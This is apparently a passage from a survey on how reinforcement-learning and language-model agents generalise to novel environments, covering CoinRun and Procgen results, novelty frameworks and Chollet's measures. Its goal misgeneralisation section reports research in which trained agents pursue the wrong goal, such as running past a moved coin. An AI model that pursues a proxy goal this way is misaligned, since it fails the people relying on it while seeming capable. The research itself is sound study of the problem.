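| Yellow, 8 tiles a side | The agent has seen this size and colour together | Interpolation |
| Red, 10 tiles a side | It has seen each value, but never together | Recombination |
| Yellow, 16 tiles a side | The size is beyond the trained range | Extrapolation |
| Purple, 8 tiles a side | The colour is new, and colours have no order | Extrapolation |

Kirk and colleagues call recombination "combinatorial interpolation". In their example, training varies friction between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, or varies gravity over the same range while friction stays at 1. Testing with both at 0.5 is recombination, and testing with friction at 0.2 is extrapolation.

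They expect interpolation along an ordered factor, such as size, to be easiest, followed by recombination, then extrapolation along an ordered factor. They expect extrapolation to a new value of an unordered factor, such as colour, to be hardest. Their reason is that standard reinforcement learning gives no grounds for expecting a sensible response to an entirely unseen value. This ranking is a reasonable default, but it depends on the agent as well as the test. An agent that never used colour will find the purple room no harder than a yellow one, but may well fail in the room with 16 tiles a side.

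These categories rely on the convex hull, which was useless for photographs but is more useful here because there are only a few factors and each has a meaning. However, someone has to list those factors. Many benchmarks generate their levels from a random seed, and level 7,001 isn't between levels 7,000 and 7,002 in any helpful sense. With seeds alone, as Kirk and colleagues note, the main thing an experimenter can vary is how many levels the agent trains on.

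### CoinRun and Procgen

Researchers at OpenAI ran the best-known experiments of this kind. At the time, researchers commonly trained and tested game-playing agents on the same levels, which gave little indication of how the agents would do on others. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the character starts at the far left and a coin lies at the far right, with obstacles and enemies in between. Collecting the coin earns the only reward. A program generates each level from a seed, so the supply of levels is practically unlimited.

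They trained most agents on fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and one agent on an unlimited supply, of which it played about 2 million. Each agent trained for 256 million steps. They then tested the agents on new levels from the same generator, without further training. The table gives average scores out of 100 for the better of their two main network designs.

| Training levels | Training score | Test score | Gap |
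|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4 | 66.6 | 32.8 |
| 500 | 99.2 | 80.3 | 18.9 |
| 1,000 | 97.7 | 84.8 | 12.9 |
| 4,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 1.8 |
| 16,000 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 0.3 |
| Unbounded | 98.1 | 98.3 | −0.2 |

In a maze game where the agent saw only the 9 × 9 patch of cells around it, the gap took longer to close. It was 24 points with 1,000 mazes, still almost 12 with 16,000, and less than 1 with 64,000.

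The team's next benchmark, Procgen, extended the approach to 16 games. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) found that agents overfitted small training sets in almost all the games, and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance. They also trained agents on levels in a fixed order, where an agent had to complete each level to reach the next. The agents became competent at the first several levels in most games, but when the researchers randomised the order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about levels in general.

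Every agent in the CoinRun experiment had the same amount of practice and only the variety of levels changed, so it is unusually clear that coverage closed the gap. The rise from 66.6 to 97.8 involved no adaptation in the sense used here, because the weights were fixed during the test and the networks had no memory of earlier steps. An agent's response to a given picture therefore could not change.

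Training on 16,000 levels seems to have taught the best agents a skill that works on new levels, rather than a memorised route through each one. Learning each route is an easy way to earn reward when there are 100 levels, but with 16,000 it's probably easier to learn when to jump. But the evidence for that skill covers only levels from this generator. Robotics researchers rely on the same effect in domain randomisation, where they vary a simulator widely in the hope that reality will fall within the range.

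Network design and training techniques also affected the test scores. With the same 500 levels, the weaker network design scored 70.5, almost 10 points below the better one. Cobbe and colleagues also reduced overfitting with 500 training levels by using standard techniques such as masking random parts of the picture. The size of the gap between training and test scores therefore reflects both the coverage of the training levels and how the agent learns from them.

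### Language-model agents in unfamiliar environments

Agents built on language models fit a similar framework. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) defines their environments as decision processes in which the agent receives observations, such as web pages or the output of code, instead of the full state. The agent's actions are mostly text. This avoids the requirement for a fixed set of actions, because the same agent can write a search query in one environment and an instruction to open a cupboard in another.

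*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) trained agents by reinforcement learning in one environment and tested them in others. The environments included WebShop (a simulated online shop), ALFWorld (household tasks described in text) and SearchQA (question answering with search). Most of the trained agents outperformed the baseline in unfamiliar environments, even when those required different actions and background knowledge. But they gained less there than in their training environment, and sometimes they got worse. The results also depended heavily on the test environment, so an average over several environments doesn't reliably predict performance in a new one.

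*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) examined which properties of a training environment predict an agent's success in other environments. Success correlated strongly with how much information the agent has to process in each state and how much planning the tasks require. Realism and similarity of wording mattered less. Training on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, led to better generalisation in SciWorld, a text simulation of science experiments, than training on the more realistic ALFWorld. Adding information to the states was enough to improve performance in other domains.

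The Sokoban result counts against the simplest version of the coverage explanation, in which practice helps only with similar tasks. But "unseen" in these studies means only that an environment was absent from the reinforcement learning, and pretraining may have covered it well. Training on Sokoban may have strengthened a general habit of planning, while pretraining supplied the knowledge of science. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026) reports strong transfer for mathematics, code and science, which are common in pretraining data, and minimal transfer for sparser domains such as abstract logic. This pattern fits that account, but it is weak evidence about the cause, because abstract logic also differs from the other domains in other ways.

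Some evidence also suggests that narrower coverage in a later stage of training harms generalisation. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* found that supervised training before reinforcement learning helped prevent agents from forgetting earlier skills, but made them generalise less well to domains that the supervised data left out.

Scores on real websites are harder to interpret. In *Fara-1.5*, Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used supervised learning instead of reinforcement learning to train web-browsing agents to imitate recorded runs by a stronger agent built on GPT-5.4. These runs took place on live websites from a large index of public addresses, and on six synthetic sites for activities such as email and scheduling. On Online-Mind2Web, a test with 300 tasks on 136 popular websites, the 9-billion-parameter version completed 63.4% of the tasks, compared with 34.1% for the team's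 previous model, and the 27-billion-parameter version completed 72.3%.

These gains are large, but popular public websites are also a likely source of training tasks, so the scores don't separate skill on unfamiliar sites from practice on familiar ones. To measure transfer, evaluators would have to keep whole websites out of training and report results on those sites separately.

The *Fara-1.5* agents may also be vulnerable to the compounding errors that Ross and colleagues described. A recorded run joined the training data only if it passed three checks, including one for efficiency. The efficiency check tends to remove runs that went off course before succeeding, which are the most likely to show how to recover from a mistake. Awadallah and colleagues did try to keep the teacher close to what its students could do. For example, they stopped it from using complicated web addresses to skip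 steps, because smaller models find this hard to copy. But the students may still have few examples of how to recover from their own mistakes.

### Moving the coin

All of these experiments summarise an agent's performance with a single score, such as its average reward or success rate. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that such a score can hide much of what an agent does. They trained agents on CoinRun levels with the coin in its usual place at the right-hand end, then tested them with the coin in a random accessible place. The agents still avoided the obstacles and enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

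This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent remains capable after a shift but earns little reward because it behaves as if it were pursuing a different goal. An agent that fell into the first pit would instead show a capability failure. During training, "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward, so the rewards did not favour learning the first over the second.

An agent that learns the wrong goal may not learn a single, coherent one. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the agents that reached it went through and kept moving right in all 114 cases. Yet the part of the network that estimates future reward assigned its highest values to positions just before the wall. In another game, the agents earned reward by opening chests. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agents went out of their way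 to collect all the keys, although half the keys were useless.

Sometimes it isn't clear whether the agent is wrong. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze and then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. That is a mistake if the designers wanted lines, but nothing in the training specified whether they cared about shape or colour.

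More levels of the same kind don't solve the problem. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent on 100,000 *CoinRun* levels with the coin at the end, ten times as many levels as Cobbe and colleagues needed to close the gap in Procgen. The agent still ran past coins placed elsewhere. A small number of levels that distinguish the two goals does help. Langosco and colleagues found a great improvement when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect coins anywhere in the level. The agent extrapolated well beyond the coin positions in its training data, so the spread of the data can matter less than whether they rule out the wrong goal.

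The experiment by Armstrong and colleagues also shows how reward can mislead. Their standard agent collected the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 shifted levels, which looks like partial success. But a crude policy that only ever moved right, with random jumps, collected it in 55.50%, simply because the coin was often in the way. They suggest that the trained agent's small advantage came from avoiding monsters and lava. (Their paper promotes a proprietary algorithm, but this comparison doesn't depend on it.)

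Reward alone doesn't show why an agent fails. Suppose two agents each collect the coin in 60 of 100 shifted levels. The first always heads for the coin but dies on the way in the other 40. The second runs to the end of every level and passes the coin without collecting it in the other 40. The first needs practice at jumping, and the second needs levels in which the coin isn't at the end. Langosco and colleagues argue that the second kind of failure may be more dangerous in a more powerful system, because a capable agent with the wrong goal can do more harm than an incompetent one. Total reward also doesn't show how quickly an agent recovers after a change.

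The same measure can miss a failure to adapt. In training, the level ended when the agent touched the coin, so an agent that reaches the far wall with the level still running has evidence that something has changed. An adaptive agent might then turn back and look for the coin. The agents that Langosco and colleagues trained had no memory of earlier steps, so they couldn't change their strategy in response. Yet any that happened to hit the coin on the way earned the same reward as an agent that had looked for it.

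One remedy is to count different kinds of failure separately. Langosco and colleagues distinguished between dying or getting stuck and reaching the end without the coin, and compared their agents with one that treats the coin as invisible. They also proposed a more general test, which compares how probable an agent's path would be if it were pursuing a goal and if it were following a fixed pattern of actions. In a small grid world, this test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy heading for the wrong square was goal-directed, and 0.07 for one that had broken down. But the test needs a list of possible goals, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. Counting failures by kind is much easier, but it can reveal a wrong goal only if the evaluator has thought to look for it.

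## Formal definitions of novelty: world, observation and agent

When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in CoinRun, the world and the image on the screen changed, but the agents kept running to the right. Whether such a level is "novel" depends on which of these facts we consider. *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2021) defines novelty separately for the world, for what the agent observes and for the agent's own processing. The framework is a template, and its users must specify several parts for their task.

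### The parts of the framework

The world state, w, describes everything relevant to the task at one moment. For a dead-key room in the grid world, it would include the position of every object and the rule that toggling the ball opens the door.

The agent has no direct access to w. It receives an observation, x, through a perceptual operator, P:

x = P(w)

In the grid world, P turns the room into the 7 × 7 patch of numbers that the agent sees. P includes the sensors and any processing of their data before it reaches the agent. All of this counts as external to the agent. P can also change over time, for example when a camera lens gets dirty.

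The agent has an internal state and a recognition function, which takes the latest observation and the current internal state and returns a new internal state and an action. The designer may reserve a set of internal states, N, for inputs the agent flags as new. N can be empty, and effectively was for the CoinRun agents, which could only choose moves.

The experience record, E, lists every world state the agent has experienced. It is separate from the agent's memory, so if the agent forgets a room, the room stays in E and doesn't become novel again.

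A dissimilarity function measures how much two world states differ for the purposes of the task, as a number that is zero or higher. D_w compares the states themselves, and D_o compares them after P is applied. Two distinct states can have a dissimilarity of zero if the difference doesn't matter to the task. Each function has a threshold, δ, above which the difference is large enough to count.

Regret is the loss from the agent's action minus the loss from the best available action. World regret depends on the full truth about the world, so only an evaluator who knows that truth can calculate it. Boult and colleagues call this evaluator an oracle. Observation regret compares the agent's action with the best that an agent could do given the observations it receives. An agent can estimate its own regret, but the estimate may be wrong, because the best decision on limited data can still turn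 out badly.

With these parts in place, a new world state w′ is a world novelty if

min D_w(w, w′) > δ_w, taking the minimum over all w in E

World novelty occurs when even the most similar state in the record is too different from the current one. Observation novelty is defined the same way, using the dissimilarity function D_o and the threshold δ_o. Agent novelty occurs when the recognition function maps the observation to a state in N, or can't map it to any state. If an agent mistakes a new object for a familiar one, there is no agent novelty.

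Because the definition uses a minimum, one close match makes a state familiar. If an agent met a single dead-key room among ten million training rooms, a later, similar dead-key room is not a world novelty, although the agent probably learned nothing from the first. World novelty therefore doesn't measure how thoroughly training covered such states. Boult and colleagues partly allow for this by letting a world state include probabilities, so a change in how often things happen can be a novelty even if no new object appears.

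### When world, observation and agent disagree

The three kinds of novelty can occur separately, and their combinations have names. *Handwriting Recognition with Novelty* (Prijatelj, Grieggs et al., 2021) applies the framework to software that transcribes handwritten pages, identifies the writer and recognises the overall appearance of the page. Most of the examples in this table come from that paper.

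| Subtype | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | World, observation and agent novelty together | The page contains an unknown character, and the system flags it |
| Imperceptible | World novelty without observation novelty | The paper has an unfamiliar microscopic composition, which a camera can't capture |
| Faux | Observation or agent novelty without world novelty | Camera noise adds marks to the image that are not on the page |
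| Ignored | World or observation novelty without agent novelty | A CoinRun agent runs past a coin in an unfamiliar place |
| Managed | World novelty with almost no regret | The text is in a new language but uses a familiar alphabet |
| Nuisance | World regret and observation regret differ significantly | The system keeps reading a stain as a letter |

The subtypes overlap. If an agent gets through the purple rooms by habit, without registering the colour, the novelty is both ignored and managed. Boult and colleagues say explicitly that an agent may ignore every novelty and still perform well.

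These distinctions matter for scoring. If an evaluator penalises an agent for not reporting a change its sensors can't detect, the score reflects the sensors. An agent that reports a faux novelty may be right that its input is new, even though nothing in the world is.

In practice, the number of kinds of novelty depends on how researchers fill in the template. In the handwriting study, the agent's internal state is the label it predicts, so agent novelty is the same as novelty in perception, as Prijatelj and colleagues note.

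### Gravity and a sideways force

Boult and colleagues applied their framework to CartPole, a standard simulation in which an agent pushes a cart left or right at each step to keep a pole upright on it. The agent fails if the pole leans by more than 12° or the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre. The world state includes gravity (normally 9.8), the length of the pole, the strength of a push (10) and any constant sideways force on the cart (normally 0). The agent observes only the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity.

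No single observation reveals a change in gravity, because a pole leaning at 3° looks the same whatever the gravity is. Boult and colleagues therefore compare what happens next. For each state that an agent visits in the changed world, they consider the action that an optimal agent for the ordinary world would choose, and calculate where it would lead under both the ordinary and the changed physics.

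D_o = average of (next observation, ordinary physics − next observation, changed physics)²

The dissimilarity is the average squared prediction error of an agent that is optimal in the ordinary world and then has to act in the changed one. Two runs in the same world have a dissimilarity of zero even if the pole starts at different angles. The same approach would work for the dead-key rooms, because it compares the results of actions instead of the agent's initial views.

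The reference agent is near-optimal and looks one step ahead. It simulates a push to the left and a push to the right, then picks the one that should leave the pole closer to upright. The simulation uses fixed values for gravity and the other physical quantities, and the agent never updates them, so it can't adapt.

When Boult and colleagues changed gravity or the length of the pole within reasonable limits, the agent earned as much reward as before, even though its simulations used the wrong values. The same was true when they changed the strength of the push, unless the push was too weak to counter gravity or so strong that it immediately threw the pole out of range. A sideways force reduced the reward, and the reduction grew with the difference between the real force and the one the agent assumed.

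This is probably because the agent has only two actions. Gravity pulls the pole further towards whichever side it already leans, so a wrong value for gravity affects how fast the agent expects the pole to fall, but rarely which push is better. A sideways force acts in the same direction whichever way the pole leans, so it can change which push is better.

Changed gravity is therefore a novelty in both the world and the observations, with a dissimilarity above zero, but an agent that cannot adapt still scores as well as before. A high score in a novel environment does not by itself show adaptation, even when the evaluator has formally defined the novelty and measured its size. A weaker agent might do worse when gravity changes and then recover by adapting, but its final score would be no better than that of the agent that never changed. To interpret the score, we need to know how well the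 best non-adaptive agent does in the same changed world.

A fall in reward doesn't by itself make a test useful either. If the sideways force is greater than 10, the pole will fall whichever way the agent pushes. Reward collapses, but regret stays close to zero because the best available action fails too. In a useful test, an agent that keeps its old behaviour loses reward that a better-informed agent could have earned.

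In *NovPhy*, Gamage, Pinto and colleagues (2023) built a similar condition into a set of tests based on the video game Angry Birds. They paired each novel task with a normal one that has a different solution, so that repeating the old solution would not work. They point out the drawback that novelty becomes trivial to detect, because the agent only has to notice that its usual solution has stopped working.

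CartPole also gives a clearer example of nuisance novelty than the stain. Boult and colleagues imagine an invisible pendulum that hangs above the pole and sometimes hits it. An agent with full information could prepare for the blow, but one that receives only the four observed numbers may have no way to predict it. World regret can then be high while observation regret is low, and a score based on world regret would penalise the agent for something it could not see.

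### Novelty as a change to the environment

Boult and colleagues define novelty relative to an agent's record of experience. Langley's (2020) *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents* instead treats novelty as a transformation of the environment alone. It proposes a framework for describing the environments of physical agents and how those environments can change, with an emphasis on sudden, long-term changes. Gamage and colleagues list some of the types of transformation he describes, including changes to space and time, to structure, to processes and to constraints.

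The novelty working group of SAIL-ON, a research programme on open-world novelty run by the US defence research agency DARPA, developed a longer classification with eight levels: objects, agents, actions, relations, interactions, environments, goals and events. The levels help test designers cover a wide range of changes and find out which ones a given agent can't handle. According to Gamage and colleagues, a simulator based on Monopoly covered the first three levels, with changes such as extra dice and a reordered board, and NovGrid covered the first two. *NovPhy* has one novelty for each of the eight levels and applies each to five physical scenarios, such as rolling and falling.

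The programme defines novelties as situations that violate an explicit or implicit assumption in the agent's model of the external world. This doesn't quite match its hierarchy, because the definition depends on what the agent assumes, whereas the hierarchy sorts novelties by which part of the environment is different.

The levels can also be hard to tell apart. In a dead-key room, we could say that an object has changed because the ball has a new property, that the "toggle" action has a new effect, or that the ball and the door interact in a new way. Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck (2023), in *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments*, wrote formal tests for the eight categories, which had previously been defined only informally. They accept that other researchers may reasonably disagree with these tests, and that their formal language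 allows more than one description of the same change.

They also make a simpler distinction that seems easier to apply. An R-transformation changes the dynamics of the environment, meaning what results from actions and natural events. A T-transformation changes the process that generates scenarios, including the starting conditions and the measure of performance. The dead-key rooms are an R-transformation, while the purple rooms are a T-transformation because only the generator has changed.

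Once we define novelty as a transformation, a program can produce it. In *Transforming Environments to Evaluate Agent Adaptation*, Dannenhauer, Reifsnyder and colleagues built a generator that edits environments written in PDDL, a language for planning problems. A PDDL description lists the types of object, the facts that can hold, and the preconditions and effects of each action. The generator can make 24 kinds of edit, such as adding a precondition to an action, removing an event or changing a probability. The researchers estimated that single edits could produce at least 42,794 different environments for a planning problem called Termes and 1,570,323 for another called Data Network.

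Most random edits would make poor tests, so Dannenhauer and colleagues define three conditions for a change that an agent has both a reason and an opportunity to learn about:

- The change is relevant if some policy performs differently in the old and new environments.
- It is noticeable if some policy almost always leads to different experiences in the two environments.
- It is controllable if some policy does better in the new environment than the policy that was optimal in the old one.

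Controllability is the condition that changed gravity fails in CartPole, at least for the reference agent's choice between two pushes, and it excludes a sideways force too strong to resist. (The printed formula allows the two policies to tie, which would let every change through, so the wording is a better guide than the formula.)

Their experiment tested only relevance. They generated 136 single edits to the Data Network environment and created ten problems for each. For each problem, a planner made one plan using the new rules and another using the old rules, and they ran both plans in the new environment. If the plans' costs differed on any of the ten problems, the change counted as relevant. This procedure measures whether knowing about the change affects the result, so it is closer to controllability than to the formal definition of relevance, which makes it more useful for testing adaptation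 than its name suggests.

None of this refers to what any agent knows. Dannenhauer and colleagues left that out so that they could use the same novelty to test agents that represent the world in different ways.

### Novelty relative to an agent

Goel, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *NovelGym*, take the opposite view and call novelty "an intrinsically agent-relative concept". They define an aspect of the world as novel for an agent if the agent has not experienced it or cannot derive it from its current knowledge. For example, a flipped room layout is novel for an agent that relies on a fixed layout, but may not be for one that navigates with laser distance sensors. Novelty can also be irrelevant to the agent, as the height of a lamp is to a robot vacuum cleaner.

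Because that definition joins its two conditions with "or", meeting either one is enough. *RAPid-Learn* (Goel, Shukla and colleagues, 2022) required both, so that something is novel only if the agent can neither derive it from its knowledge nor learn about it from its past experience. In the recombination test, for example, the agent has never seen a red door in a large room, but it may be able to work out how to open one. Read literally, the 2024 definition counts that room as novel, unlike the 2022 definition. *RAPid-Learn* also assumes that a novelty makes the agent's plan fail, which rules out managed novelty.

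A further definition depends on the agent's internal representations. Liu, Robertson and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents*, give each new example a novelty score for every class the agent has learned, based on how far the agent's representation of the example is from its representation of the class. The lowest of these scores determines whether the example is novel:

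novelty(x) = min over known classes i of μ(h(x), h(class i))

Here h is the agent's internal representation, and μ is a scoring function that the designer chooses. The example is novel if its score reaches a threshold and a new class could be created for it, though novelty doesn't always require a new class. If an agent has learned the class "animal" from dogs and chickens, a tiger is novel but can join the existing class.

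Liu, Mazumder and colleagues (2022), in *AI Autonomy*, add contextual novelty, in which a familiar thing appears where the agent has little reason to expect it. Their example is a deer in a crowded city street. But a rare value isn't necessarily novel. A chief executive's salary may be far from everyone else's at the company, but if the agent already knows about it, it is only an outlier.

Boult and colleagues define novelty relative to the agent's history, which an outside observer could record, while Liu and colleagues define it relative to how the agent represents that history. Suppose two networhave trained on the same pictures, but one has learned to ignore colour. A purple key may be novel to one network and familiar to the other under the definition that uses internal representations, but under a definition based on history alone it is equally novel to both, provided the evaluator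 uses the same dissimilarity function and threshold. Beyond the agent's own experience, these definitions take into account at most the knowledge that developers built into it, whereas Chollet also takes into account situations that the developers had met themselves.

### Comparing agents with different histories

Molineaux and colleagues object that under an agent-relative definition, we can compare two agents on the same novelty only if they have identical prior experience. In a made-up example of this difficulty, agent A has trained only in ordinary rooms, and agent B has trained in rooms with hundreds of different opening mechanisms, including balls. A succeeds in 55 of 100 dead-key rooms, and B succeeds in 85.

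If novelty is a change to the environment, both agents faced the same novelty and B handled it better. Someone choosing between them may need to know only that. But B could have scored higher because its training covered similar situations, and calling the test "novel" without saying for which agent would hide this possibility.

If novelty is relative to the agent, the dead-key rooms are novel for A and familiar to B, so the two scores no longer measure the same thing. Even a test that is novel for both agents may be more novel for one of them. For example, a door that opens when the agent stands still would be new to both, but it may be less of a departure for B, which has spent its training searching for mechanisms.

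Goel and colleagues recommend controlling for such differences by comparing each agent with a similarly capable one that isn't designed to handle novelty. For B, this might be a copy with the same training but no memory of the current episode. If the copy succeeds in 83 of the 100 rooms, almost all of B's score comes from habits that work without adaptation. If it succeeds in 20, B probably relies heavily on what it learns during the episode. This comparison works under either definition because A and B don't need to have had the same training.

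Molineaux and colleagues are therefore right about rankings, but their objection isn't a reason to leave the agent's experience out of the description of a test. They acknowledge that agent-relative definitions help identify how prepared an agent is for new challenges. An evaluator can report both the transformation and what each agent had encountered before. This is easy in experiments like CoinRun, where the researchers choose every training level. It is much harder for agents built on commercial language models, where the choice of definition also has more effect on what a score appears to mean.

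### Lists, measures and thresholds

Boult and colleagues object on more basic grounds to defining novelty through a generator. They argue that if a theory constructs its novelties from defined worlds, defined states and a list of possible transformations, these form a closed world by definition, so the theory must be incomplete. Their own definitions are implicit. Their functions check whether a given state is novel without generating any novel states, just as the equation of a circle lets us check whether a point is on the circle without telling us how to draw it.

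I think this argument is right about what a generator can guarantee. A generator that edits PDDL descriptions can't produce a change that PDDL can't express, and developers with access to the generator can train their agents on its output. Dannenhauer and colleagues reply in effect that there are too many possible transformations for anyone to enumerate. This isn't very reassuring for single edits, since a computer can work through 1.6 million environments. Two edits in a row produce about 2.5 trillion, if the second step offers as many options as the first. No developer will work through all of those, but an agent trained on a large sample may still learn what such edits tend to look like.

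But the argument also applies, to some extent, to the implicit definitions. Somebody has to choose what the world state includes before anyone can calculate a dissimilarity. In CartPole, the world state was a short list of physical quantities and limits, which doesn't include the invisible pendulum until somebody adds it. Boult and colleagues acknowledge that the world may change in ways that even the oracle did not assume. Their approach lets evaluators classify a surprise after it has happened, provided they can describe it. It doesn't supply the tests, and any real experiment will contain a finite number of them.

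The choice of dissimilarity function is just as open. Boult and colleagues considered using the straight-line distance between world states in CartPole, but this depends on the units. An increase in gravity of 2 metres per second squared would count for a hundred times as much if it were expressed as 200 centimetres per second squared. Their measure based on predictions avoids this problem, but it depends on the reference agent. If no optimal agent is available, the evaluator has to use another, which may change the dissimilarity.

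For CartPole, the dissimilarity threshold is zero, so any difference counts as a novelty. Taken literally, this would make gravity of 9.81 novel to an agent that had trained with 9.8. A higher threshold would exclude such cases, but the framework leaves the user to choose it. The handwriting study uses labels to decide what is new in the world, so a writer who isn't in the training set is new even if their handwriting is almost identical to that of someone who is.

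Because dissimilarity depends on the task, these choices can also change how we describe a failure. Suppose an agent fails in the purple rooms. If the evaluator's function ignores colour because colour doesn't affect how doors work, the agent failed at something familiar. If the function includes colour, the agent failed to cope with a novelty. Boult and colleagues warn against deciding too confidently in advance what matters to a task, since novel states can affect it in unpredictable ways.

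Prijatelj, Ireland and Scheirer (2025) keep these choices in a later generalisation of the framework, *Identifying Information from Observations with Uncertainty and Novelty*. They replace the separate spaces for world, observation and agent with one general structure made up of a set of possible states, a dissimilarity measure and a record of observations. Researchers can combine several copies of this structure to describe a particular system. Prijatelj et al. write that the structure is sufficient "as long as the space and measure capture the novelty of interest".

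Prijatelj and colleagues add an account of how much evidence it takes to recognise a novelty. They consider a learner with a set of hypotheses about the process that produces its observations. When the observations rule out every hypothesis, the learner has evidence of something outside the set. If chance plays a part, the learner can rule out hypotheses only to a chosen level of probability, and it may need many observations to do so.

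This affects how we should judge an agent in a dead-key room. If the right key always opened the door in training, a single failure is enough to show that something has changed. If doors jammed at random on one attempt in ten, a single failure is unremarkable, but three in a row would happen by chance only once in a thousand. An agent with that training would have good reason to try the key three times before turning to the ball, even though it might look slow to adapt.

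## Whose experience counts: the system, its developers and people

An agent that expects doors to jam now and then may have learned that expectation in thousands of training rooms, or a developer who had watched many doors jam may have written it into the code.

Chollet uses the term system-centric generalisation for generalisation judged only against the system's own experience. Developer-aware generalisation, described earlier, also counts the developer's experience.

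The difference is clearest for a program that never learns. In Chollet's example, an engineer studies a development set of N images and writes a classifier out of fixed rules, such as "pointed ears and whiskers mean cat". The program has no training data, so every image is new to it, including the N images the engineer studied. If only the program's experience counted, a perfect score on those N images would be generalisation. Developer-aware generalisation is the program's performance on images outside the development set.

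Chollet notes that the two definitions coincide if we treat the developer as part of the system. This is easy when the developer is one engineer with one folder of images, but large companies develop commercial language models, and nobody has a record of everything their staff and contractors have seen. Test designers therefore rely on secrecy. Chollet published his definitions with the first ARC benchmark, a set of coloured-grid puzzles in which the test-taker infers a rule from about three examples, and he kept 200 of its tasks private. Secrecy can keep developers from seeing the test items, but they can still prepare for tasks of the same kind.

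### Degrees of generalisation

Chollet also ranks systems by how far they generalise.

| Degree | What the system can handle | Chollet's examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | Cases that involve no uncertainty | A noughts-and-crosses program that works through every possibility; a sorting algorithm with a proof of correctness |
| Local | New cases from a known distribution, after dense sampling of it in training | A classifier that tells cats from dogs in new photographs |
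| Broad | A wide category of related tasks, including situations its creators could not have foreseen | A robot that can make coffee in a kitchen it has never entered |
| Extreme | Entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones | Humans, and possibly other intelligent species |

He calls local generalisation "robustness" and broad generalisation "flexibility". His "robustness" therefore refers to where the test cases come from, whereas for the purple keys the word referred to whether the old behaviour still works.

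The border between local and broad generalisation depends on what the developers know. Chollet classifies tests on unseen CoinRun levels as local because the levels come from a generator that developers know in advance. He proposes a harder test, in which developers train a system on one game and an arbiter secretly prepares variants of it. The simplest program that plays the original game perfectly must not be able to play the variants perfectly. The score is how much experience the system needs to reach a set skill level on each variant, adjusted for how much the variant differs from the original. For instance, a system trained on the team strategy game Dota 2 might have to learn the rival game League of Legends.

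By this standard, the dead-key rooms test broad generalisation only until the developers think of them. Once a developer reads about the ball that opens the door and adds such rooms to the generator, the same rooms test local generalisation.

### Generalisation difficulty

Chollet quantifies the distance between training and test using algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of computer programs. The algorithmic complexity of a string, H(s), is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity because a short loop can print them, but almost certainly no program much shorter than the full list can print the results of a million coin tosses. The relative complexity H(s₁ | s₂) is the length of the shortest program that produces s₁ when given s₂ as input. Programs are strings too, so we can use these definitions to measure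 how much information one program provides about another.

For a given task, let Sol be the shortest program that reaches a chosen level of skill in the test, and let TrainSol be the shortest program that performs perfectly on the training situations. Then

generalisation difficulty = H(Sol | TrainSol) / H(Sol)

This is the fraction of the test solution that the shortest training solution doesn't provide. It is 0 if the shortest training solution already passes the test, and close to 1 if that solution doesn't help. Chollet describes it as the fraction "explained by" the training solution, but his formula gives the unexplained remainder.

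Chollet illustrates the idea with labelled points on a line. The training points are −0.75, labelled "false", and 0.15, labelled "true". One of the shortest programs that fits them is "true if x is above 0". This program fails on the test point, −0.1, which is labelled "true". A longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. The shortest training solution leaves out anything not needed to fit the training points, and some of that may be useful later.

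Generalisation difficulty is probably zero in the purple rooms. "Fetch the key" is a shorter instruction than "fetch the key if it is yellow or red", so the shortest training solution also works for purple keys. An agent may still fail there, because it may have learned a different solution. Generalisation difficulty depends on the task and its training situations, not on what a particular agent has learned from them.

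It also measures how much information is missing, not how hard that information is to find. Suppose a door opens only after the right sequence of 20 left and right turns. The sequence takes 20 bits to write down, or 2% of a 1,000-bit solution, but an agent that guesses has about a million sequences to try. Chollet mentions the effort needed to construct a solution as a related concept, but this ratio does not include it.

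The first ratio ignores whatever the system had before training. The developer-aware version adds the initial system to what we already have:

developer-aware difficulty = H(Sol | TrainSol, initial system) / H(Sol)

If a developer has written the rule "when the door stays shut, toggle everything", the initial system already contains much of the missing information, so the developer-aware difficulty is lower. But the formula counts only the experience that developers build into the system. If they had seen the whole test and built nothing in response, the difficulty would be unchanged, although success would no longer satisfy Chollet's verbal definition. Evaluators can partly enforce the verbal definition by keeping tasks secret, whereas the formula depends on built-in information that nobody can measure directly.

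### From difficulty to intelligence

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills, given what it started with and what it then learned. This requires two more quantities:

priors = [H(Sol) − H(Sol | initial system)] / H(Sol)

experience = sum over training steps of [H(Sol | system) − H(Sol | system, new data)] / H(Sol)

Priors are the share of the solution that the initial system already provides, so irrelevant knowledge adds almost nothing to them. Experience is the relevant new information the system receives at each step, so noise adds nothing to it. If a fast learner absorbs all it needs in 10 steps and a slow learner needs 100 steps of the same material, the formula counts only the first 10 steps for the fast learner and all 100 for the slow one.

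Each task then contributes

value × skill × expected [developer-aware difficulty / (priors + experience)]

and the system's intelligence is the average over a chosen range of tasks. The value is a subjective weight for how much we care about the task. The expectation covers the different courses that training might take, and a course that doesn't lead to the required skill contributes nothing.

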